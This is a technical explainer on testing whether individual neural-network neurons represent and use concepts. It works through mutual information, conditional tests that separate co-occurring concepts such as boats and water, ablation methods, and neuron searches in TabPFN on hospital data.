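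In general, three equations can't determine four unknowns. Suppose a concept applies only when two independent neurons, each on half the time, are both on. Each neuron carries 0.311 bits of information about the concept, and together they carry 0.811 bits. The redundant part could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and the synergistic part anything from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. Determining these values requires a further definition, and researchers have proposed several that give different values.

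The decomposition is also hard to use in practice. It has 18 parts for three neurons and 166 for four. Estimates for pairs also need far more data than estimates for single neurons. With ten bins per neuron, a pair has 100 combinations of bins. For an unrelated yes/no label and the 352 visits in the smallest TabPFN sample, the upward bias is about 0.2 bits for a pair, compared with 0.018 for a single neuron, and most of the pair's bias would look like synergy.

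Amjad and colleagues suggested the decomposition for studying neurons in 2018, and Knauer and colleagues name it as a next step for ConceptTracer. It could help them most in reverse, splitting the information that two concepts give about one neuron. "Boat" gives 0.163 bits of information about the on/off neuron and "water" gives 0.658. Both labels together also give 0.658, because water alone determines whether the neuron is on. The unique and synergistic parts for "boat" are therefore both 0, and all of its 0.163 bits are redundant with "water". Selectivity counts those bits twice and still gives "boat" a score of 0.20.

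## Ruling out a concept that merely occurs together with another

The on/off neuron detects water, but its saliency of 0.35 for "boat" would easily pass the permutation test. Shuffling all 1,000 photographs breaks every link between the neuron and boats, including the indirect one through water. To find out whether the neuron responds to boats themselves, we have to compare photographs with and without a boat, first among those that show water and then among those that don't.

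### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information does this in one number:

I(neuron; boat | water) = H(boat | water) − H(boat | neuron, water).

Conditional mutual information measures how much the neuron reduces uncertainty about boats for somebody who already knows whether there is water. To calculate it, we split the photographs by their water label, find the ordinary mutual information in each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. The neuron is on for all 170 photographs with water, so its activity doesn't distinguish the 80 with a boat from the 90 without. It is off for all 830 others, so its activity doesn't distinguish the 20 with a boat from the rest either. The mutual information is 0 bits in both groups, so the average is also 0 bits.

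In the reverse calculation, by contrast, I(neuron; water | boat) is 0.494 bits, so most of the neuron's information about water remains after we account for boats. Water therefore explains the neuron's association with boats, and not the other way around.

A value of zero is only meaningful if a better neuron could have scored higher. The maximum is H(boat | water), which is 0.306 bits here. Two other invented neurons show the range:

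| Neuron is on for | Information about boats | The same, given water |
|---|---|---|
| Every photograph with water | 0.163 bits | 0 bits |
| Every photograph with a boat | 0.469 bits | 0.306 bits |
| Only the 20 boats away from water | 0.069 bits | 0.136 bits |

Conditioning on the water label raises the mutual information between the neuron in the last row and the boat concept, because the neuron responds to exactly the boats without the water label. Conditional mutual information includes information that only the neuron and the water label together provide, so it can exceed ordinary mutual information.

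Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, studied a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan. A linear probe scored higher for employment status than for any other concept they compared, except age itself. But employment depends on age, and they found no significant association between the network's prediction and employment status once they controlled for age and seven other concepts.

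### Shuffling within groups

A conditional score needs its own significance test, because small groups produce imbalances by chance:

1. List the concepts that often accompany boats, such as water, harbours and life jackets.
2. Choose one companion and group the photographs by its label.
3. Calculate the neuron's mutual information with "boat" in each group and take the weighted average.
4. Shuffle the boat labels within each group and recalculate. Do this many times.
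5. Compute the p-value from the share of shuffles that match or beat the real score.
6. Repeat for the other companions. The association has to survive all of them, so the largest p-value counts.

Each shuffle leaves 80 boat labels among the water photographs and 20 among the others, which preserves the link between boats and water. The neuron's score can therefore clearly exceed the shuffled scores only if its activity carries information about boats that the presence of water doesn't already give. Knauer and colleagues shuffle all visits together, so their test can't distinguish a response to one concept from a response to another that occurs with it.

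A concept can pass the test when we condition on each companion concept separately, even if a combination of companions explains the neuron's response. Conditioning on several companions at once can rule out that combination, but each yes/no companion doubles the number of groups. Five would split the 352 visits in the smallest TabPFN sample into 32 groups of 11 visits on average. The estimate's upward bias also grows. With ten bins, it rises from 0.018 bits for one group to as much as 0.074 bits for four. The shuffled scores have the same bias, so the test remains valid but loses power.

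The test also needs cases in which one concept occurs without the other. If every boat were on water and every water photograph had a boat, all neurons would score zero, including a perfect boat neuron. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that nothing can separate such concepts without further assumptions, although a couple of exceptions are enough in theory. A significance test needs a few more. Suppose all 100 boats are on water and only one water photograph has no boat. Even a perfect boat neuron then gets a p-value of 1/101, because one shuffle in 101 leaves the labels unchanged. For the p-value to stay below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for 55,296 pairs, at least four water photographs must have no boat.

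Mistakes in the companion's labels cause false positives. Suppose annotators overlooked the water in 17 of the 170 photographs, 8 of them with boats. The neuron is on for these 17, which are now counted in the "no water" group, where boats are otherwise rare. Its conditional information about boats rises from 0 to 0.024 bits, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ in a single test. A label that is too coarse has the same effect. If the neuron responds more strongly to large areas of water, and boats tend to be on large ones, a yes/no label for water won't remove all of the association between the neuron and boats.

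Near-duplicate labels cause the opposite error. Conditioning on "body of water" removes all the neuron's information about "water", and vice versa, so the test would rule out both labels. As with selectivity, a person has to decide which labels count as competing concepts. No statistical adjustment can remove the influence of a co-occurring concept that nobody has labelled or measured.

### Many companions at once

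A probe can control for more companion concepts than grouping can. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the representation under study. The difference in the probes' performance estimates what the representation adds. For a neuron, we can use all the companion labels as the baseline. This avoids splitting the data, but the result covers only the relationships that the chosen probe can express.

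Subtracting separate scores can give a different result from conditioning. The neuron for boats away from water has 0.069 bits of information about boats, and the water label has 0.163. Subtraction gives −0.094 bits, which makes the neuron look useless, although it adds 0.136 bits to what the label provides. Hewitt and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in ELMo, an early language model. When they subtracted the input layer's score, the next two layers had 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about parts of speech. When they conditioned on the input layer instead, the two layers had 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so half of the apparent decline between them came from information already available in the input layer.

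Rane and colleagues extend the idea to a whole layer with ICON, a method that divides the variance of the layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and the true outcome. When concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variance to the concept that contributes most. It reports the variance that no label explains as a separate quantity.

If a layer consisted only of our on/off neuron, and we ignored the outcome, ICON would attribute 100% to "water" and nothing to "boat". Without the water label, it would attribute 31% to "boat" (the square of the 0.56 correlation between the two labels) and leave the other 69% unexplained. Selectivity would be 1 in that case, which wouldn't show that a label is missing.

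ICON was tested on a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without one artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. The classifier was then analysed with images in which this artefact often accompanied melanoma. As the correlation between the two was raised from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact, while ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. The classifier could not have learned to rely on an artefact that was absent from its training images, so the probe's result was a false positive.

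However, ICON is far from exact. In simulations with known answers, its error at two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative at each layer. It assumes linear relationships, and its rule for shared variance is a convention that can understate a weaker concept's contribution. It also scores whole layers, so it can't replace a test of an individual neuron.

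### Inputs that pull the concepts apart

Alternatively, we can choose photographs in which boats and water are unrelated, so that we don't need to condition on water afterwards. With 50 photographs of each combination (boat on water, boat elsewhere, water alone, neither), the on/off neuron has 0 bits of ordinary mutual information with "boat" and 1 bit with "water".

The difficult part is choosing the negative examples, the inputs without the concept. In the politician example from Gurnee and colleagues, names alone can't separate politicians from political content. Replacing the other names with random words creates a new problem, because very few random words refer to people, so a neuron for any person would now pass as a politician neuron. The following table shows which inputs tell the candidates apart:

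| Input | Politician neuron | Political-content neuron | Person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's name | On | On | On |
| An athlete's name | Off | Off | On |
| Political text without names | Off | On | Off |
| A random word | Off | Off | Off |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the three neurons, so a good dataset needs many inputs of both kinds.

A random sample of negatives can miss a rare concept that also activates the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Suppose a text has a million words, with 1,000 in titles and 1,100 in headings, and the neuron activates on all of these and no others. If we compare the title words with 1,000 random other words, only about one of the random words will come from a heading.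 The neuron then looks almost perfect, although its precision in the full text is 48%.

Testing a neuron beyond the original dataset can reveal co-occurring concepts that nobody had thought to check. Gurnee and colleagues had found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athletes. They then averaged each neuron's activation for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, but the hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

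If suitable inputs are scarce, researchers can make them. They can generate images, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training data may still influence those images. Written rules give more control. Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well the results matched each concept.

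The probes' performance stayed stable until the correlation reached about 0.5, then deteriorated. "Boat" and "water" have a correlation of 0.56, so our example would already fall in the range where probes deteriorate. One type of autoencoder, trained on differences between the activations for pairs of inputs, stayed stable even at a correlation of 1. Its performance started lower than the probes', but its stability supports using matched pairs. The models' original coordinates separated the four concepts less cleanly than the autoencoders' features did, which is another reason to check a single coordinate against several concepts.

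Another approach corrects the directions that represent concepts. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied directions in image classifiers that point from activations without a concept to activations with it. Beards and neckties often occur together in photographs of celebrities, so their directions were similar. Adding a penalty for directions that aren't perpendicular made these two almost perpendicular, and they still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before.

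Similar directions don't show that the network confuses the concepts. If a layer had one perfect boat neuron and one perfect water neuron, the differences in mean activation for "boat" and "water" would still have a cosine similarity of 0.86, because boats are usually on water. Likewise, making two directions perpendicular doesn't show that the network treats the concepts separately. Erogullari and colleagues also tested synthetic birds, 70% of which combined a given beak with a particular tail. The remaining 30% could provide evidence that the network treats the beak and tail separately.

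### The input columns as a baseline

Even if no other concept explains an association, the network may have contributed little to it. An easy way to check is to calculate the saliency of each raw input column as though it were a neuron. Neither TabPFN study reports this comparison, which is especially important for the hospital data.

The 64 inputs include columns for a patient's other illnesses. *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives these columns from the diagnostic codes of hospital admissions within, for example, five years of the visit, and groups the codes into the categories of two standard indices, Charlson and Elixhauser. The concepts in the search are also diagnostic codes. Somebody with a record of heart failure will probably receive that diagnosis again, so a neuron that copies the heart failure column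 will seem to detect the new diagnosis. This is the same problem as in the boat example, with the old record in place of the water and the new diagnosis in place of the boat.

The April fronts contained four specific codes: obesity (E66), electrolyte disorders (E87), depressive episodes (F32) and heart failure (I50). All four have a matching category in the indices. We would expect this if the neurons copied the columns, but it doesn't prove that they do. The neuron for E87 is also in layer 0, the first of the 24, where the network has done little processing.

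Knauer and colleagues think that neuron may reflect something more sophisticated. One input column covers all fluid and electrolyte disorders, but the neuron is more salient for E87 than for volume depletion (E86), so the network might distinguish between them. However, a neuron that merely copied the column could show the same difference if past disorders predict one code better than the other. For example, if the column were on for 300 of 1,000 visits, including 140 of the 200 with E87 and 40 of the 100 with E86, the copy would have a saliency of 0.18 for E87 and 0.01 for E86. Calculating the real column's saliency for both codes would show whether copying explains the difference.

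The January concepts have no such obvious counterpart, since neither index has a category for congenital malformations or transport accidents, but other columns could still explain the neurons' responses to them. In the hospitalization task, the search selected neuron 49 in layer 8 for transport accidents. Knauer and Rodner report that during visits with that code, the columns most informative about its activation were hospital stays in the past three months, oxygen saturation and the urgency rating. They suggest that the neuron may combine signs of a chest injury. It could also respond to patients who have rarely been in hospital, if accident victims are healthier than other patients. Conditioning on recent hospital stays would test this. The list of columns can't, because it describes how the neuron's activation varies among accident victims, not what distinguishes them from other patients.

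We should condition on one column or a few at a time. With the surrounding cases fixed, the full row of inputs determines every activation, so conditioning on all 64 columns would leave 0 bits for any neuron. The network can only make the information in those columns more accessible. For example, neuron 145 in layer 22 is salient for circulatory diseases, and its activation is related to the heart-rhythm and high-blood-pressure columns. If its saliency exceeds that of every single column, the network has probably combined several of them. A logistic regression on the raw columns would then show whether a weighted sum of them does as well as the neuron.

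### A network with random weights

Searching an untrained copy of the network provides another baseline. Muratore and colleagues found that training VGG-16 can lower the information its units carry as well as raise it. Units in the untrained network carried more information about brightness than trained units did, especially in the first layer. Small sets of random weights often have mostly the same sign, so the unit's output rises or falls with overall brightness. Training produces positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, which makes the unit less sensitive to brightness and more sensitive to contrast. In later layers, however, trained units carried less information about contrast than untrained ones.

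For TabPFN, we could run the search on several random copies and record the highest saliency for each diagnosis. Individual coordinates don't correspond between copies, so we can compare only the highest scores or the whole distributions. If random copies reach the same saliency for E87, the trained network's E87 neuron is not evidence that training produced a representation of electrolyte disorders. The network might still use that neuron, because training can build on information that was available from the start.

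### The network's own prediction

A neuron may also be salient for a diagnosis because it tracks the outcome that the network predicts. Knauer and colleagues took their coordinates from TabPFN's target column, the vector that holds a visit's outcome if it is known and yields the prediction if it isn't, so it should contain a lot of information about the outcome. They don't state which visits the vectors came from, but the sample sizes they give are for training visits, whose outcomes TabPFN receives as input. If they used those vectors, a neuron could be carrying the true outcome.

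Such a neuron would be informative about any diagnosis related to the outcome. Suppose half the patients in a sample die, and 30% of those who die have a certain diagnosis, compared with 10% of the survivors. A neuron that is on for patients who die then has 0.047 bits of information about the diagnosis. After a Bonferroni correction for 55,296 pairs, this is just short of significant in a sample of 352 visits, but over three times what is needed with the 1,318 visits of the intensive-care task.

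To check for this, we can group visits with similar predicted probabilities, calculate the neuron's information about the diagnosis within each group, and shuffle the diagnoses within groups. If TabPFN received the true outcomes, we should condition on those as well.

Conditioning on the prediction can mislead because the prediction is a consequence of what the network represents. If a network predicted death solely from heart failure, its prediction would be identical to its heart-failure signal, so conditioning on the prediction would remove even a genuine heart-failure neuron's information. Conditioning can also create an association. Suppose two unrelated illnesses each affect half the patients, and the network predicts a high risk for anyone with at least one of them. A high-risk patient without the first illness must have the second, so a neuron that detects only the first has 0.189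 bits of information about the second given the prediction, but none without conditioning. We should take an association seriously only if the neuron is informative about the diagnosis both with and without conditioning.

Predicted risk probably does not explain neuron 113, the January neuron for congenital malformations. A neuron that tracks risk should be informative about many diagnoses, but neuron 113 ranked near the bottom for most other diagnoses. Risk could more easily explain the April neurons for mental disorders (F) and depressive episodes (F32), which were on the fronts for intensive care, critical outcomes and hospitalization. If patients with these diagnoses seldom need intensive care, a neuron that tracks low risk would be salient for them, and mutual information would not show that it responds to risk.

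## Testing whether the network uses the neuron

Even if a neuron's association with a diagnosis passes every check for co-occurring concepts, later layers may not use the neuron. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input and makes no other change to the network.

### What to replace the activation with

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describe several replacement values that researchers use. The table shows them for the on/off neuron from the boat example (1 with water, 0 without).

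| Method | Replacement value | Effect on the on/off neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Changes only the 170 photographs with water |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average activation | Gives every photograph 0.17, a value the neuron never has |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on a randomly chosen input | Changes about 28% of the photographs, always to 0 or 1 |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its activation on a matched input without the concept | Gives a lake scene the value for the same scene without the lake |
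| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms the network's performance least | Depends on the later layers |

Zero is a natural replacement value for a neuron that outputs 0 when it detects nothing. For other neurons, it can be an extreme value. If a neuron's output averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, setting it to zero puts it 50 standard deviations below its mean. The network's output may then change because later layers have never received such a value, rather than because they use the neuron's information.

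This problem is worse in transformers, where all components read from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to shrink a language model to the parts that a task needs. With zero ablation, the shrunken model had to keep more components to perform well. According to the paper, this is because zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers outside their normal range.

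Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in image classifiers, where replacing feature maps with their means did more damage than replacing them with zero. This is probably because many of these units are off for most images, so using the mean switches them on slightly for every image. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, though they found that the mean did slightly less harm in a few cases.

TabPFN is a transformer whose coordinates can be positive or negative, so zero has no special meaning. Resampling from other visits is safer because it uses only values that the neuron takes. Repeating the test with a second method also helps. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reran its main experiments with mean ablation.

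### When another neuron does the same job

Silencing a neuron may change nothing if the network has a second copy of it. If we silence each copy separately, we could wrongly conclude that the network uses neither, even though silencing both would impair it.

This happens in real networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network withstood damage partly because several units represented the same features. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Meyes and colleagues in which removing two neurons together often did more harm than the combined harm from removing each alone.

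Removing units may do less damage to networks that generalise well. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the same images. Removing units harmed the five that did best on new images less than the five that did worst. It also harmed networks trained on the true labels less than networks that had memorised random labels. A weak effect from removing one neuron is therefore normal in a network that generalises well.

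The remedy is to remove neurons in groups, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer with 192 coordinates has 18,336 pairs and over a million triples. Sajjad and colleagues list several shortcuts, such as removing neurons with correlated activations together, but these can miss the group the network uses.

### Pushing the activation in both directions

Ablation removes information, but we can also supply false information by switching the water neuron on for a photograph of a street or off for a photograph of a lake. If the predicted probability of "boat" rises in the first case and falls in the second, the network is using the neuron as we would expect.

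In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared the two kinds of intervention in M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT. Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, so they are similar to TabPFN's. They wanted to change one grammatical attribute of a word, such as its tense, without changing the word itself. For example, an intervention succeeds if it turns "makes" into "made", but not if it turns "makes" into "prepared" or "and".

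To shift a neuron from one attribute value to another, such as present to past, they used

new activation = old activation + α × (average for past − average for present).

The multiplier α was largest for the neurons ranked as most important. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 made the model predict the wrong word in 49% of cases. In 37% of cases, the model kept the word and changed only its gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero (ablation) caused errors in just 1% of cases and never changed only the gender. In most experiments, about 400 neurons in layer 2 could be set to zero without affecting the output. Ablation alone would have suggested that the model did not use the gender neurons.

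However, the shifts were very large. In the reported results, α was 8 for the top neuron, so its activation moved by eight times the difference between the two averages. Our water neuron would have an activation of 8 instead of 1. The experiment shows that later layers *can* respond to these neurons, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at ordinary activations. A shift equal to the difference between the averages would test normal use better.

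Antverg and Belinkov also asked whether the neurons that carry the most information are the ones the model uses. They ranked neurons in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by their contribution to a classifier that assumes normal distributions, and by the difference in mean activation. The table shows how often shifting the top neurons in layer 12 changed only the intended attribute. The brackets give the number of neurons beyond which shifting more brought little improvement.

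| Attribute | Linear probe | Normal-distribution classifier | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The normal-distribution classifier had the best ranking for predicting the attribute from a few neurons, but it did worst in this table. The difference in means did well here, although it was usually behind in prediction. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model holds and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

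The comparison favours the difference in means, though. The formula shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, so the neurons this ranking puts first are shifted the most. The linear probe may share some of this advantage, because in most cases its ranking had the most neurons in common with the difference in means. Shifting every neuron by the same number of standard deviations would be fairer.

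### A procedure for one neuron

These results suggest the following test for a neuron that is salient for boats:

1. Before changing anything, choose the output that should change if the network uses the concept, and one that shouldn't. Here, these could be the predicted probabilities of "boat" and "dog".
2. Replace the neuron's activation with resampled values on photographs that played no part in finding the neuron.
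3. Record the change in the predicted probability. Accuracy is less sensitive, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 may leave the predicted class the same.
4. Do the same for other neurons in the same layer that are about as active but have low saliency for boats. Match them on both the mean and the spread of their activations.
5. Compare the neuron with these controls. If it has a larger effect than all 39 of 39 controls, for example, the p-value is 1/40, or 0.025.
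6. Shift the neuron towards its average with the concept and then towards its average without it, and check that the output moves in opposite directions.
7. If nothing happens, find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with this one and repeat the test on the whole group.

Without matched controls, an active neuron might look important only because removing it changes the network more than removing a less active one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted how much damage its removal did, even though this total doesn't measure the unit's response to any concept.

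A water neuron can pass this test too if the classifier relies on water to recognise boats. Silencing the on/off neuron might have this effect:

| Photographs | Recognised as boats before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 boats on water | 72 | 48 |
| 20 boats elsewhere | 10 | 10 |
| All 100 boats | 82 | 58 |

With the neuron silenced, the network recognises 24 fewer boats, so it clearly uses the neuron. But all of the losses are boats on water. The neuron was already off for boats on trailers or in sheds, so silencing it could not affect them. Silencing a boat neuron would affect recognition in both groups. The test of use therefore has to separate boats from water, just as the test of association does.

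TabPFN predicts an outcome and not a diagnosis, so choosing which output to measure takes more thought. If it uses a heart-failure neuron to predict death, shifting the neuron towards its average activation in patients without heart failure should change the predicted risk for patients who have the condition, but have little effect for those who don't, since their activations are already near that average. The averages should come from the same surrounding cases as the prediction, because in Gupta and colleagues' experiment a direction computed from one set of cases had almost no effect on others.

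The two TabPFN searches measured associations, so the neurons they found still need such a test. Neuron 113 would be a good place to start because it is in the last layer and feeds only the network's output stage, so no later layer can make up for its loss. It may be hard to find enough visits with congenital malformations.

### Do informative neurons matter more?

If saliency and selectivity were good guides to which neurons the network uses, removing neurons with high scores should do the most damage. Between 2018 and 2020, experiments on image classifiers tested similar ideas. They mostly measured information about the network's output classes, whereas saliency also covers concepts that are not outputs.

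Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks and measured how much the error on new images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's class selectivity hardly predicted the increase (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the error less. Mutual information with the class was generally a poor predictor too.

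Zhou and colleagues showed that removing a unit can barely change these averages yet greatly reduce accuracy on single classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, they found a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

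Over half the units in the bed unit's layer each lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for at least one class when removed. Removing random directions from the layer lowered accuracy less for the worst-hit class, which is evidence that the network's own units matter. Removing more selective units lowered accuracy more for the worst-hit class but less overall.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. After ten removals, accuracy on that class had fallen by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made a negligible difference. They call the chosen units the "most informative", but they selected them by the drop in accuracy, not by mutual information. The result shows that a class can depend heavily on ten units, but it doesn't show that a search for neurons with high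 mutual information would find them.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with each labelled concept, which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 39% of units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Class selectivity did about as well, at 38%. Such scores are therefore a useful but unreliable hint about what a unit does for the network.

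### Simpson's paradox across layers

Amjad and colleagues found another reason why a neuron's information about the class might appear unrelated to its importance. They trained small, fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They trained 50 networks per setting for the first two datasets and 35 for CIFAR-10, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single unusual network. They then ranked the neurons by mutual information with the class and removed increasing numbers of them, starting from the top or bottom of the ranking.

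When all the neurons in a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing random ones, so the uninformative neurons seemed to matter most. The effect was severe in networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training.

Within each layer, however, removing the least informative neurons usually did less damage than removing random ones, and removing the most informative did more. This was the case at least in networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero.

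This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group changes direction when the groups are combined. Six invented neurons show how it works:

| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information with the class | Accuracy lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 bits | 6 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 bits | 7 points |
| C | 1 | 0.3 bits | 8 points |
| D | 2 | 0.7 bits | 1 point |
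| E | 2 | 0.8 bits | 2 points |
| F | 2 | 0.9 bits | 3 points |

Within each layer, the correlation between information and damage is a perfect 1. For all six neurons together, it is −0.84.

In the real networks, neurons in the first layer detected general features, such as parts of a pen stroke, that individually carried little information about the digit. The second layer combined these into features more specific to a class, so its neurons carried more information, but many were redundant. In a network for recognising clothing, removing the 50 least informative of the 100 neurons in the second layer had a negligible effect. When both layers were ranked together, removing the least informative neurons first mostly removed first-layer neurons, which deprived the second layer of its input.

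Neurons in a layer can be highly redundant. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, about 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, yet Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons before the network lost its ability to classify.

Amjad and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox reconciles their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues. It may explain only part of the difference, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer of their convolutional networks separately and found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. Other differences between the studies could also matter. Morcos and colleagues removed only one unit at a time in this experiment, which is when redundancy most hides a unit's importance. They also used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link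 between information and importance in networks trained with it.

A search of TabPFN should compare neurons within a layer. The January surprisals rank a coordinate in layer 1 against one in layer 12, although removing one could have very different consequences from removing the other. For the same reason, the control neurons in an ablation test must come from the same layer as the neuron under study.

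### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a neuron from a trained network shows what the network does without it, but the rest of the network learned to work with that neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore asked whether networks need to learn selective units. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the units' average class selectivity index, and trained 20 networks at each strength of the term.

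With normal training, ResNet18 reached an accuracy of 51.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs, and had an average selectivity of 0.35. Penalising selectivity until it fell to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. Even when selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the normal network. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and the strongest reward reduced it to about 25%.

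The networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, which the penalty would not measure. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations.

This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective units. But it doesn't show that a normally trained network makes no use of the selective units it has, since another network can solve the same task in a different way. It is also weak evidence about units that are selective for concepts. A unit that detects water may help to recognise ferries, lighthouses and swimming pools, so its *class* selectivity would be fairly low, although it could be perfectly selective for water. A penalty on class selectivity might not suppress such a unit.

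### When information counts as representation

Whether a neuron has to pass a test of use also depends on what we mean by saying that it represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for research on language models. Applied to the water neuron, they are:

- **Information.** The neuron's activation carries information about water.
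- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The neuron can get it wrong. For example, it might switch on for a shiny blue car park and lead the network to report a boat.

Saliency can establish only the first. Ablation is relevant to the second if it shows that the network uses the neuron's information about *water*. The neuron's 0.163 bits about boats do not meet this criterion because they are redundant with its information about water. Switching the neuron on for a photograph of a street can test the third.

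The third criterion is controversial. Harding includes it because, if correct representations explain why a system succeeds, incorrect ones should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone, so the possibility of error doesn't belong among the criteria for recognising representations. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which may suit applied research but not a general account. For example, the network might use the water neuron to recognise ferries but not dogs, and on Harding's account the neuron would then represent water only when the task is recognising ferries.

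Other researchers doubt that one definition of representation can serve every purpose. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels. At the first, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it. Saliency tests for the first level, a linear probe for the second and an intervention for the third.

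Baker and colleagues stress that the third level is no more correct than the first. Information alone is enough to study how a network separates different properties of its input, or how much a layer discards. It is also enough to answer practical questions about what the activations reveal. For example, if a hospital shares a network's activations, anyone who can read a diagnosis from them has learned something private, even if the network never uses that information.

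But the first level is so broad that a person's heart rate counts as representing their excitement, and green leaves count as representing past sunlight. It also can't identify errors. Baker and colleagues give the example of somebody who wears prism glasses that flip the image and reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, but it carries exactly as much information about the location as anyone else's, because the flipped position determines the true one. Mutual information has the same limitation for neurons, since it does not change if we swap "on" and "off".

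Information alone also doesn't settle what a state represents. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a piece of texture, and at the first level it represents all three. By the same standard, the on/off neuron represents both water and boats.
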